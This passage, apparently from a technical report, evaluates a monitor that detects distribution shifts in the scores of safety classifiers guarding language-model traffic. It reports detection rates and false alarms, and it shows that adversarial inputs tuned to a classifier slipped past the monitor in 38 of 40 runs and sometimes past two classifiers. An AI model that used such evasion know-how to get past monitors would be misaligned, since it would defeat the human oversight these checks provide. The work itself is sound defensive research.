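Monitoring can alert the team to a shift that may have made its held-out results out of date. Leong's monitor compared a classifier's most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones, and raised an alarm if the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeded a limit set on harmless data. In 694 of 800 simulated runs (86.8%), across four classifiers and five kinds of shift, it detected the shift and raised no alarm on a matching stream without one. With the 100-score window, detection took about 40 inputs on average. The false alarm rate was between 2% and 10%, depending on the classifier.

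These shifts were much easier to detect than most real ones because each simulated stream changed abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a separate simulation with a smaller share of harmful inputs, the same monitor needed that share to be 20% to detect the change in at least 80% of runs. Methods that accumulate small deviations over time reached the same detection rate at 4%, after about 930 inputs. Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged only 0.05% of production traffic, so even a large relative increase in attacks could go unnoticed. Varied harmless traffic also raised the monitor's false alarm rate 5.4-fold until Leong recalibrated it.

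Inputs aimed at the classifier are even harder to detect, because they succeed by getting the same scores as harmless ones. Leong streamed 22 such inputs through the classifier they targeted, and the monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs. Comparing the classifier's scores with a second classifier's worked better, flagging 37 of 49 inputs that had fooled the first. But when the simulated attacker also took a second classifier into account, both classifiers gave low scores to 11 of 20 prompts.

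The team also cannot tell from an alarm which candidate is now the best. That takes new labels, and a simple random sample of traffic would contain very few harmful conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 100,000 has about ten. The team can instead sample more heavily from conversations that any candidate scores highly, while giving every conversation some chance of selection. It then weights each conversation's loss by the inverse of its sampling probability. The team knows these importance weights exactly because it set the probabilities.
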